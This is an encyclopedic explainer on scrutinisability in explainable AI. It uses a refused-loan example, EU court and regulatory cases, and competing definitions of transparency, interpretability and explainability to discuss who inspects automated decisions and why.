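# Scrutinisability in explainable AI and how people inspect the path from data to decision

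## What there is to inspect between data and decision

Scrutinisability is one of the aims of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. A system is scrutinisable if someone can examine the steps it took from its data to a particular decision and check whether they are sound. This has become pressing because banks, employers, hospitals and courts now use systems whose decision rules no person wrote.

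A refused loan shows most of what there is to inspect. Suppose an applicant enters her income, debts, occupation and address on a bank's website. The bank's system adds a credit agency's data about her, scores the risk that she will not repay, and sends her a refusal. Regulators have already dealt with cases like this. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to the fines database Enforcement Tracker. The bank had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income, who then asked for the reasons. "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision," the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, said in the IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a €492,000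 fine that Hamburg's regulator imposed on another financial company over similar refusals.

### Past cases and their labels

The path to the refusal starts years before the applicant opens the website, with the bank's records of old loans. Each record contains what the bank knew about the borrower at the time and a label saying whether the loan was repaid or defaulted. Somebody has to decide what counts as a default, such as one missed payment or three months of arrears. The bank has labels only for people it lent to, so nobody can say whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

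Problems in the data can affect the later steps. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, warns that real-world data have missing entries and skewed samples, and that people often collected them for another purpose. Leaving out a sensitive item may not help. The briefing notes that a criminal justice system without data on ethnicity may still have postcodes, which can correlate with ethnicity. The same could happen in lending.

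At this stage, there could be a record of where the data came from, what people did to them and what choices they made along the way. The EU's AI Act requires such a record for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring that denies people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under *Annex IV* of the Act, the maker has to document how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the training data. That duty is not yet in force for credit scoring. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes in June 2026, and the new deadline is 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) takes the view that the package mainly gave more time. With such a record, a person could ask whose loans the data describe, which years they cover and who decided what counted as a default.

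### Training and the model it leaves behind

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs. The bank's model takes in an applicant's details and produces a score. The larger system around it includes the website, the feed from the credit agency and the rule that turns a score into an answer.

The model contains parameters, numbers that determine how much each piece of information counts and in which direction. Training sets these parameters. In outline, the training program starts from more or less arbitrary values, runs an old loan through the model, compares the output with the label and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over many loans. The developers then test the model on old loans that they kept out of the training. Throughout the process,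 people choose which details to include, what kind of model to use, which errors to count as worse and when to stop.

Many current systems use a neural network, a model made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, called a bias. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then passes z through a fixed function and sends the result to the next layer. The weights w and the bias b are the parameters, and *AI-ANNE* (2025) explains that training adjusts both. The arithmetic is simple, but the largest models have billions of weights, which makes the full computation hard to inspect.

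In traditional programming, a person writes the rule, for example that the bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income, and another person can find that line and object to it. A trained network has no such line. Anyone with access can read every weight, but if the network behaves as though it followed a rule about debts, that rule is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and that most units seem to do several jobs at once. Publishing the source code would not help much. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) quotes a 2016 passage in which Kroll and colleagues explain that the rule emerges from the data, so the code shows how the learning works but reveals little about what was learned.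 For example, the same training program would produce a tumour detector if it were given X-ray images instead of loan data.

AI systems can now extract a little information from network weights that people cannot read. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which the language model GPT-6 Astra identified the game a small network had been built to play from its weights alone. The paper's own experiment gave another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the complete weights of small convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. The model recovered real structure, including the kind of data used in training. But it reported reading the beginning and end of the file closely and only sampling the middle, and several of its specific claims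 failed when the researchers checked them against the weights. So far, this method gives an inspector a second account that itself needs checking, and only for networks far smaller than those in wide use.

From this stage, the bank can keep the training code and settings, the test results, the finished file of parameters and a version number. *Annex IV* also requires the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the makers designed the system to optimise for, and signed and dated test reports. A person might ask how often the model was wrong in testing, and whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others.

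### One applicant's data, score and refusal

The applicant's details first enter the path when she presses "send". They are inputs and do not change the parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that parameters change while developers build a model and usually stay fixed once it is in use. Everyone who applies in the same month is therefore normally assessed with the same parameters. The useful record at this stage is an exact copy of the inputs, with the source of each item, because ordinary mistakes occur here. For example, the credit agency may have attached a stranger's debt to her name.

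Next, the model combines her details with its parameters to calculate a score, such as an estimated probability of default. The bank could store the intermediate results, or it could keep the inputs and the version of the model it used and run the calculation again. Either would let someone check whether the score follows from her data. The bank then decides by comparing the score with a threshold that a person at the bank chose. A stricter threshold accepts fewer people who will not repay, but it also turns away more who would have. The model's weights do not show why the bank chose that threshold, so inspecting the choice requires a dated record of the reason for it.

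In the last step, a loan officer may look at the score and decide, or a program may send the refusal automatically. If no human takes part in a decision this significant, EU data protection law generally lets the applicant demand that a person step in. An inspector could use a log to check who or what issued the refusal, what was on the officer's screen, and whether officers ever depart from the score, since their involvement means little if they never do.

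A case from Vienna shows how these records fit together. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score. That score showed her to have very good credit standing, the opposite of the result on which the operator had acted. The Austrian court appointed an expert to say what she would need in order to make sense of this, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the answer:

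- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after the woman's score. Without that list, she could follow the company's account of its formula but could not tell whether the company had used it. The expert's requests all concern the scoring company's calculation. They leave out the rule by which the phone operator turned a poor rating into a refusal, though the path from data to decision ran through both firms.

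### The system in general and the single decision

Someone can inspect how the system treats applicants as a whole or how it treated a particular applicant. Researchers call these global and local explanations. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines a global explanation as an attempt to explain the whole model and a local one as relating to a single prediction. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, draws a related distinction between explanations of a process and explanations of an outcome.

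A successful inspection of the model as a whole does not guarantee a successful inspection of a single decision, or the reverse. A general inspection might establish that the bank's model refuses people from one district twice as often as others with similar incomes, without showing whether the district affected the decision on our applicant, whose debt alone may have been far over the limit. Her file might also contain the right data and a correct calculation even though the system learned from badly chosen loans. A bank can examine its model before anyone applies, but people can inspect a single decision only after it has been made. By the time they do, the bank may have replaced the model, which is a practical reason for keeping old versions.

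The two also depend on each other, as the Vienna expert's request for other people's scores shows. To check one result, a person needs to know the general rule and have some evidence that the company applied it.

### Who inspects, and which part of the path they need

McDermid and colleagues identify eight classes of people and bodies with a stake in explanations, including patients, car drivers, insurers and accident investigators. Four are enough for the loan example.

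The model's developer mostly needs the early part of the path and the general view: the old loans, the labels, the parameters and the cases that the model gets wrong. She can handle technical detail and may never hear of the applicant.

The loan officer has one application open and perhaps a few minutes to spend on it. Before he acts, he needs the inputs, the score and some idea of how far to rely on it. McDermid and colleagues point out that a user like him may be legally and morally accountable for the consequences of the decision, even though it does not affect him directly. A full history of the training data would help him little at that moment.

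An applicant most needs to know which facts about her the bank used, whether they are right and what would have changed the answer. The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it may be more useful to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Too much detail would also be hard to take in. The computer scientist Tim Miller observes that a program may combine a million variables, while a person looking for the reason behind a decision can hold only about five to seven in mind. Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual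 Decision-Making*, also gives people a right to an explanation. The organisation using a high-risk system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants that explanation to include the specific data used.

An auditor, whether from a regulator or an outside firm, needs to see the most. She has to compare many decisions, trace the data to their origin and find out who chose the threshold. She may also see material that is withheld from the applicant. The Court held that if a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant gets. The applicant then has to rely on that authority or court for part of the checking.

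### A working definition

Scrutinisability and related terms have no agreed meanings. The Royal Society calls the use of such terms inconsistent. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) treats "explainability" and "scrutability" as two names for one ability, which covers anything from reading a robot's design documents to reconstructing its decision after an accident.

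As a working definition, scrutinisability is the degree to which a person can inspect, follow and check the path from data to a particular decision. It depends on the person, since an applicant may be unable to follow a path that a developer can. A person may also be able to do one of these three things without being able to do the others. The woman in Vienna could inspect her score and a sentence about equal weighting, but she could not follow how the one led to the other. The only check she could make was to compare the score with the refusal, and this showed that the account she had been given could not be right.

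## How researchers define scrutinisability, interpretability and explanation

A person may be able to inspect, follow or check the path from data to decision without being able to do all three, as happened with the woman in Vienna. Published definitions tend to focus on one of these abilities. Many researchers use the older word "scrutability" for scrutinisability, but they disagree about what a system must offer to count as scrutable. Researchers also disagree about the related terms transparency, interpretability and explainability, and often define one in terms of another.

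### Seeing, correcting and matching

Scrutability is a familiar term in research on user models. A user model is what a system has recorded or inferred about a person and uses to adapt to them, such as a teaching program's estimate of how well a pupil can subtract. In *Learner Control*, Kay (2001) calls a pupil's model scrutable if the pupil can see the model and the processes that contributed to its conclusions about her knowledge and skills.

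Scrutinising a program takes more than seeing its conclusion. Some teaching programs displayed a "skillometer", a gauge of the pupil's progress, which Kay welcomed as a first step but found too limited. A pupil whose gauge for subtraction reads 40% can see the program's estimate of her progress, but not which of her answers made it so low. Unfamiliar vocabulary can also make a model hard to understand. Kay gives the example of a learner who finds an entry for "minuend" in her model and does not know that the word means the number one subtracts from.

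*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) applies the idea to a personalised newspaper. Its reader, Jane, wonders about the items on Flipper films. To get an answer, she needs to see the value the system holds for her interest in such films and the evidence behind it, perhaps her own ratings or her orders from a film service. A system meets Kay's standard when users can trace what it holds about them back to the sources.

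In *Learner Control*, Kay distinguishes changing the user model from viewing it, and writes that the tools for viewing it should also help the user change it. Kay's later work emphasises control more. *Scrutability, Control and Learner Models* (2021) calls for systems that learners can both understand and control. *Scrutable AIED*, a 2023 chapter by Kay and colleagues on artificial intelligence in education, extends this demand from the user model to every part of a teaching system. It also proposes testing a system with a set of benchmark questions, at least some of which a learner should be able to answer.

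In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) list seven aims that explanations can serve in these systems, which suggest films, books or other items. Transparency means explaining how the system works. Scrutability, a separate aim, means only that explanations "allow users to tell the system it is wrong". Amazon's line "Customers who bought this item also bought" is transparent in their sense because it shows the customer how the shop picked its suggestions. But it gives her no way to reply that she bought the original item as a present. Tintarev and Masthoff would count the system as scrutable if she could.

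Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 100 papers on explained recommendations. They define scrutability as whether explanations "exactly correspond to the recommendation results", that is, whether and how the list of recommendations would change if the explanation were different. An engineer can test this without examining the inside of the model. They distinguish scrutability from transparency, which concerns the model's internal workings, and hold that neither implies the other. In their view, scrutability mainly serves the people who design the model, whereas Kay had in mind the person the model describes.

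Two measures in the survey fit this demand. Both start from the features that an explanation gives as the reason for a recommendation:

- necessity = the share of explained recommendations that disappear when the system ignores those features;
- sufficiency = the share that remain when the system keeps only those features.

The loan example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, but it would also have refused her just for having no job. Removing the debts from her file doesn't change the decision, so the explanation fails the test of necessity. Keeping only the debts still produces a refusal, so the explanation passes the test of sufficiency. A low necessity score therefore does not prove that an explanation is false. Both results also depend on how the system treats missing figures, since a model may react to a blank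 in ways unrelated to debt.

A system can let people see what it holds about them, let them correct it, or give explanations that match how it reached its decisions, and it can do any one of these without the other two. For example, a film service might have a complete profile page that shows subscribers what it holds about them and how it got there, but doesn't let them edit anything. The captions under its recommended films might be stock phrases unrelated to the calculation. A second service might have a "not for me" button but no profile page, so subscribers can correct it without seeing what it holds about them. At a third, engineers might have established that every caption matches the reason for the recommendation, while subscribers can neither open their profiles nor object to them.

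The working definition of scrutinisability covers seeing and matching, which is one form of checking. It does not cover correcting, which is better described as contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The two terms should be kept separate because an applicant may find a clear error in her bank file even if the bank has no duty to act on it.

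Some authors use scrutability more loosely. The online glossary to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines it as the potential for a human to understand and interpret an algorithm or model, a definition that is hard to distinguish from interpretability. In *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild*, Pardos, Fan and Jiang (2018) write of gaining scrutability from the neural networks behind a university course recommender. They mean that researchers can use visualisation to extract information from the networks. This is useful to the researchers but does not necessarily let a student see why she got a particular suggestion.

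### Four obstacles to understanding a decision

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish four obstacles to understanding a decision: secrecy, the need for specialised knowledge, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. Writers on algorithms often conflate these obstacles.

Secrecy is probably the most familiar obstacle to scrutiny. People may not know that a company scores them, or may not know how. The company may want to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from adjusting their details to get a better score. Disclosure does not always help, because people without training in programming can do little with source code. Selbst and Barocas point out that neither secrecy nor the need for expertise is unique to machine learning. A bank manager with paper files could also keep his rule secret or write it in jargon.

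Inscrutability remains even after full disclosure to an expert. Selbst and Barocas use the word for rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that nobody can follow them in practice. They name four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. In a linear credit-scoring model, for example, every extra €1,000 of income changes the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, the amount may vary but the direction does not, so if more income raises one applicant's score, it never lowers another's. In a model without continuity, an applicant one euro over some limit may score far worse than someone just under it. Dimensionality is the number of variables. More variables make a model harder to follow because they can act together. Ten variables form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups.

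All four properties affect whether a person can work through the model in her head and predict its output. She may be able to do this for every input or only for part of the model, for instance by knowing how the score changes with income. Selbst and Barocas regard this as the minimum that understanding could mean, because it does not require knowing why the model behaves as it does.

Selbst and Barocas call a rule nonintuitive when people can't make sense of the reason behind it. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. Anyone could read and apply such a rule, but nobody could sensibly explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because they mean a result that intuition doesn't help people understand, rather than one that is the opposite of what people expect.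 They argue that insisting on causes in place of correlations would not solve this, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness need different remedies. A simpler model or a good description of its rules can overcome inscrutability, and this has to come first because people cannot judge whether a rule makes sense until they can read it. But a nonintuitive rule remains puzzling even when it is clearly described. For that case, Selbst and Barocas recommend records of how the developers built the model and why. Whether a rule is nonintuitive also depends on the person, since a pattern that baffles an applicant may be obvious to a lender who has handled thousands of files.

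### Which part of the system a person has to understand

Authors who call a model transparent may be thinking of the whole model, its parts or the way it learned. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives each of these its own definition:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. In practice, this means taking the input and the parameters and working through every calculation in a reasonable time.
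- A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- A model has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that trained it.

Simulatability depends on size, so no type of model has it automatically. Linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are often considered interpretable, but Lipton argues that a very large one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree sorts cases by asking one question after another. If every route through it consists of 20 yes-or-no questions, the tree has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) endpoints. A loan officer could follow one applicant's 20 answers in a few minutes without coming close to understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may take two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

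A decomposable model can mislead people even though each of its parts makes sense by itself. A part might be a question, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, or a weight that links an input with an outcome. Lipton warns that such weights are fragile. The link between flu vaccination and flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a person could read the weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

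Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns how a model is trained. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give this kind of guarantee for modern deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

Later papers apply the term "algorithmic transparency" to how a model produces its output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for understanding the procedure that generates the output. Its example is a method that gives a new case the label of the most similar past case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be inspected, although it cites Lipton for the framework. Two papers can therefore both describe a model as algorithmically transparent even though one is referring to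 how it learned and the other to how it decides.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the subject differently, into three kinds of transparency. She starts from scientific computing, where researchers depend on programs that even their makers cannot fully follow. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual data and hardware used.

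Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others, and gives cases in which only one fails. Functional transparency can fail in climate models, which accumulate local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, so scientists may know the algorithm on paper and be wrong about what the program computes. Structural problems can go unnoticed in widely used software. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard packages and found coding errors by comparing the results. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip stored bits and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the algorithm or the code.

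Given a neural network's weights and an input, a person could in principle trace every unit's response and arrive at the network's answer, at least if the network is small. She would still not know what rule the network had learned or how much each unit contributed, so Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency.

Creel also objects to Lipton's idea of stepping through a calculation. A program may have one route that anyone can follow, such as the one to an error message, while the rest is too tangled to trace. Following that route does not make the program transparent. This objection is fair if the aim is to understand the system in general. But a loan applicant may care only about the route that led to her refusal, so run transparency matters most to her. Lipton's scheme leaves out this level of transparency. The Vienna expert who requested other people's scores was asking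 for run transparency.

### Are interpretability and explainability one thing or two?

Lipton used interpretability as an umbrella term that covers both transparency and post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes after a decision, from a method separate from the calculation that made the decision. For example, a diagnostic program might point to similar past patients without revealing anything about how it works. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc way, since they give reasons for what they do but nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

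Many later authors distinguish interpretability from explainability. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything a model does to clarify its functioning. They add that explainability always depends on the audience. Yet their list of terms defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which includes the active sense, so the distinction is evidently hard to maintain even for authors who insist on it.

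Researchers still disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that interpretability comes first and that a model with transparent workings can explain its results by default. Others hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default, but that an interpretable one may not yield valid explanations. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong instead defines both terms by what people do. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable. For example, a loan officer interprets a score and explains it to the applicant, who must then interpret the explanation. On this view, the two words name different activities,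 and both can occur with any kind of model.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, treat interpretable and explainable AI as opposites. They call a model interpretable if it is a "glass box" that developers and subject experts can understand directly. They use "explainable AI" to mean adding a second, approximate model, or a measure of which variables matter, to a model that nobody can understand. They argue that such explanations must fall short of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. If the second model had the same variables and mechanisms as the original, people could understand the original through it, and the original would no longer be a black box. So while the original remains a black box, the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

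This argument is strong against explaining a whole model with a simpler one, but weaker against modest claims about a single decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had €5,000 less debt. It can test that claim by running the model again with the lower figure, and the claim may be exactly right even if nobody understands the model any better. The applicant gains a claim that she or an auditor can check. She still cannot follow the path to the refusal, so the argument remains strong for anyone who wants more than a checkable claim.

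Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, also favour two terms but distinguish them differently. In their field, AI systems analyse images of tissue. They call a model interpretable if a pathologist can understand its reasoning from its structure or ordinary outputs, without an added explanation. Some complex networks meet this definition. For example, if a network outlines every cell nucleus on an image, the pathologist can compare the outlines with the tissue, which Innani and colleagues count as interpretability at the level of the output. Afroogh and colleagues, who require understandable internal workings, would presumably call the same network a black box.

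The two papers also differ on explainability. Innani and colleagues' definition requires faithful evidence alongside the output, so an unfaithful heat map would not meet it, whereas Afroogh and colleagues expect explainable AI to be unfaithful. Innani and colleagues use transparency only for disclosure, meaning enough information to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern a system. They also treat contestability as a separate term, meaning the power of pathologists and patients to inspect, challenge, override or appeal a result.

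When discussing scrutinisability, it helps to distinguish interpretable models from explanations. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow without a separate explanation. An explanation is an account that someone receives, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

### Four lenders

Four imaginary lenders show how far the terms diverge. Each refuses the same applicant, and none gives her a way to correct anything.

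The first lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income, and keeps the rule secret. The second uses a neural network with billions of weights and publishes the program and all the weights, but not the records of individual applications. The third refuses owners of certain phone models, publishes this rule, and tells each applicant which phone it recorded. These phones cost the same as others, so the rule is not a disguised test of income. The fourth keeps its equally large network secret and sends a well-written letter, generated by a separate program, that gives the applicant's debts as the reason.

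| | Secret rule | Published network | Phone rule | Refusal letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Secrecy | Inscrutability and expertise | Nonintuitiveness | Secrecy and inscrutability |
| Applicant can see what led to the refusal | No | No | Yes | No |
| Applicant can correct it | No | No | No | No |
| Explanation matches the result | No explanation | No explanation | Yes | Unknown |
| People can simulate the whole model | Staff only | No | Yes | No |
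| People can understand its parts | Staff only | No | Yes | No |
| People can understand the training | No training | No | Depends on the method | No |
| People know the algorithm | Staff only | No | Yes | No |
| People know how the code realises it | Staff only | In part | Staff only | No |
| People know what happened in this run | Staff only | No | In part | No |
| Interpretable model | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
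| Explainable decision | Yes, but withheld | No | Yes | Disputed |

A lender that decides by a simple but secret rule has an interpretable model that its applicants cannot inspect. Interpretability is a property of the model, while scrutinisability depends on who is inspecting it. An auditor with access to the rule could check a refusal in a minute, and so could the applicant if the lender published the rule, which would take one sentence.

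The published network is the opposite case. Its owner has disclosed far more than most lenders would, and could claim algorithmic transparency in the newer sense because the mathematics from input to output is open. Innani and colleagues would still ask how the data was handled, what the results were for different groups and what failures were known before calling the system transparent. If the lender also gave the applicant an exact copy of her inputs, an expert could run the network and check that the score followed from them, without anyone following the reasoning.

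The phone rule does better in the table than the other three systems, which is awkward for definitions that require only readability. The applicant can see the rule, apply it to herself and predict the result. If the lender recorded the wrong phone, she can spot the mistake. But she cannot judge whether her phone is a sound reason to refuse her. The rule still meets Lipton's criterion of simulatability. Afroogh and colleagues would probably not call the model interpretable, since they require its variables and mechanisms to fit the established knowledge of the field, and lenders have no explanation for why these phones should matter.

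Whether the refusal letter provides explainability depends on the definition. The letter is meant to make the outcome understandable, so it could satisfy Zhong's definition, although Zhong warns that this definition does not guarantee fidelity. The letter does not yet satisfy Innani and colleagues, who ask for faithfulness. The lender could settle much of this by taking 1,000 letters that give debt as the reason and rerunning the applications without the debt figures. If only 150 refusals disappeared, necessity would be 0.15. The lender would then have to test sufficiency to find out whether the other 850 applicants' debts were enough for a refusal on their own or whether the letters gave the wrong reason. The applicant cannot run these tests because she cannot put altered applications through the lender's model.

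## What inspecting a decision is meant to achieve

People inspect decisions for different reasons, and a disclosure that serves one reason may be useless for another. Selbst and Barocas identify three beliefs about why to open the "black box", a system whose workings people cannot see or follow. Some people think an explanation is good in itself. Others want explanations that the person affected can act on. A third group wants the basis of the decision disclosed so that people can judge whether it is justified.

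These beliefs lead to at least six goals: finding errors, judging whether the grounds for a decision are acceptable, contesting the decision, knowing what to change, holding someone responsible, and respecting the person affected. The goals differ in who has to see the path from data to decision and how much of it they have to see.

### Finding errors

An error can occur anywhere between the old loan records and the refusal, so finding errors requires the widest view of the process, but different people can check different parts. An applicant knows best whether a debt is hers, and she needs only a copy of her inputs to check it. Finding errors that a model has learned from its data requires people who know the subject and can see both the learned rules and the past cases.

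Selbst and Barocas retell an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who examined a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real in the hospital's records, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came in earlier and got faster treatment. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, because those records would contain the same pattern.

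Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The moon's shape and colour make this error easy to diagnose without inspecting the software. Buijsman expects many mistakes to be subtler, and thinks explanations could help developers fix them.

### Judging whether the grounds are acceptable

A bank may calculate a refusal correctly from accurate data and still base it on grounds it should not use. To judge this, a regulator, a court or the public needs to know which facts counted for or against the applicant. Selbst and Barocas argue that this is still not enough, because people who are given a description of the rules then rely on intuition to decide whether the rules make sense.

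Intuition worked in the asthma case because anyone who knew a little about asthma and pneumonia could see that the rule was wrong. It also worked for a program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the photo. Snow is not part of a wolf, and people can easily imagine how the program came to rely on it. Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that, before they looked up the original study, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They suspect that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

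Nonintuitive patterns are hard to judge because they may be true but strange. Suppose the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor could not simply dismiss the link as an accident of the data, but could not explain it either. In a real example from employment, one study found that workers who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved thought this showed that they were informed consumers, which could be right or could be a story made up to fit the result.

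People can adopt a default for strange patterns. The researchers behind the asthma and snow examples would remove patterns that are plainly wrong and might leave the strange ones in. Some legal scholars would forbid a strange pattern that disadvantages a protected group unless someone can explain it. Neither default helps people tell whether a particular pattern is sound. Strange patterns are also hard to avoid, because much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns that people would not have thought of.

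Selbst and Barocas recommend keeping records of the choices made around a model. A lender might aim to avoid defaults, to make the most profit or to reach people whom other lenders overlook, and the first two aims could lead it to train a model on different outcomes. Someone must also see how the lender uses the score. A predatory lender could use an ordinary prediction of default to find people who will accept excessive interest rates, and an inspector who understood the model completely could find nothing wrong with it.

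These records show whether the developers took care and what they were trying to do. They are weaker evidence than a good reason for the rule itself, since careful people can build a bad model. But when a pattern is strange, they may be the best evidence available.

### Contesting a decision and knowing what to change

An applicant contesting a bank's refusal needs different information depending on her objection. If she thinks the bank used a wrong figure, she needs to see the figure. But she might accept every fact in her file and still dispute that renting her home makes her a bad risk. Buijsman argues that there is no good substitute for an explanation in this case, because she cannot answer an argument she has not been given.

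Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, defines contestable systems as open to human intervention throughout their life, not only through an appeal at the end. She interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that contesting was cooperative, since people's ability to do it depended on the officials they dealt with and on others who helped them. An explanation may therefore have to make sense to an adviser or a caseworker as well as to the person the decision is about.

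An applicant who only wants to know what to change needs to see much less. A counterfactual explanation is enough, such as the bank's statement that it would have accepted her with €5,000 less debt. Selbst and Barocas regard this as useful but limited, because it leaves the rule unquestioned and moves responsibility for a bad result from the designers to the person affected. They also point out that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, who proposed these explanations, concede that someone contesting a decision will probably need to understand its logic. Knowing how much debt to pay off gives the applicant no way to argue that the debt, which might be a student loan, should have counted for less.

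### Holding someone responsible

After a mistake, an investigator wants to know who could have prevented it and how to prevent another. The most useful parts of the path to inspect are the human choices, such as the definition of a default, the threshold and the decision to send refusals without review. Buijsman describes how responsibility can get lost when people rely on an opaque system. For example, the loan officer says that he followed the score, and nobody can explain why the score was wrong.

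The bank does not have to publish everything to meet this goal. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists the exposure of trade secrets, gaming of the system, and the loss of privacy when datasets become public among the objections to full transparency. Having an investigator inspect the records in confidence avoids most of these problems.

### Respect for the person affected

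Some people would want an explanation even if it never exposed an error or changed a result. Selbst and Barocas connect this desire with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which a faceless bureaucracy makes decisions about people who cannot take part in or understand them. They also cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated with respect.

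Buijsman collects several philosophical versions of this argument. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, and Bram Vaassen argues that people need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. Seth Lazar argues that explanations are part of what makes power over people legitimate. On any of these views, the person affected has to receive the reasons herself, in a form she can use. A confidential audit might establish that the decision was correct, but she would still not know the reasons for it.

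Respect is harder to apply than the other goals. Selbst and Barocas note that it gives little guidance on which kind of explanation to provide or what to do when explanation conflicts with accuracy. Researchers can measure whether people feel fairly treated, and in one of Yurrita Semperena's experiments, explanations and a right of appeal improved participants' views of the process. But people may feel fairly treated by an unfair process, so this is evidence only of how they perceive it.

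### Whether accuracy would be enough

Several philosophers think a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. Alex John London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that a less accurate system will miss disease in more patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's results because a reliable process produced them. Maya Krishnan adds that people can look for discrimination by comparing results across groups, without explaining any individual decision.

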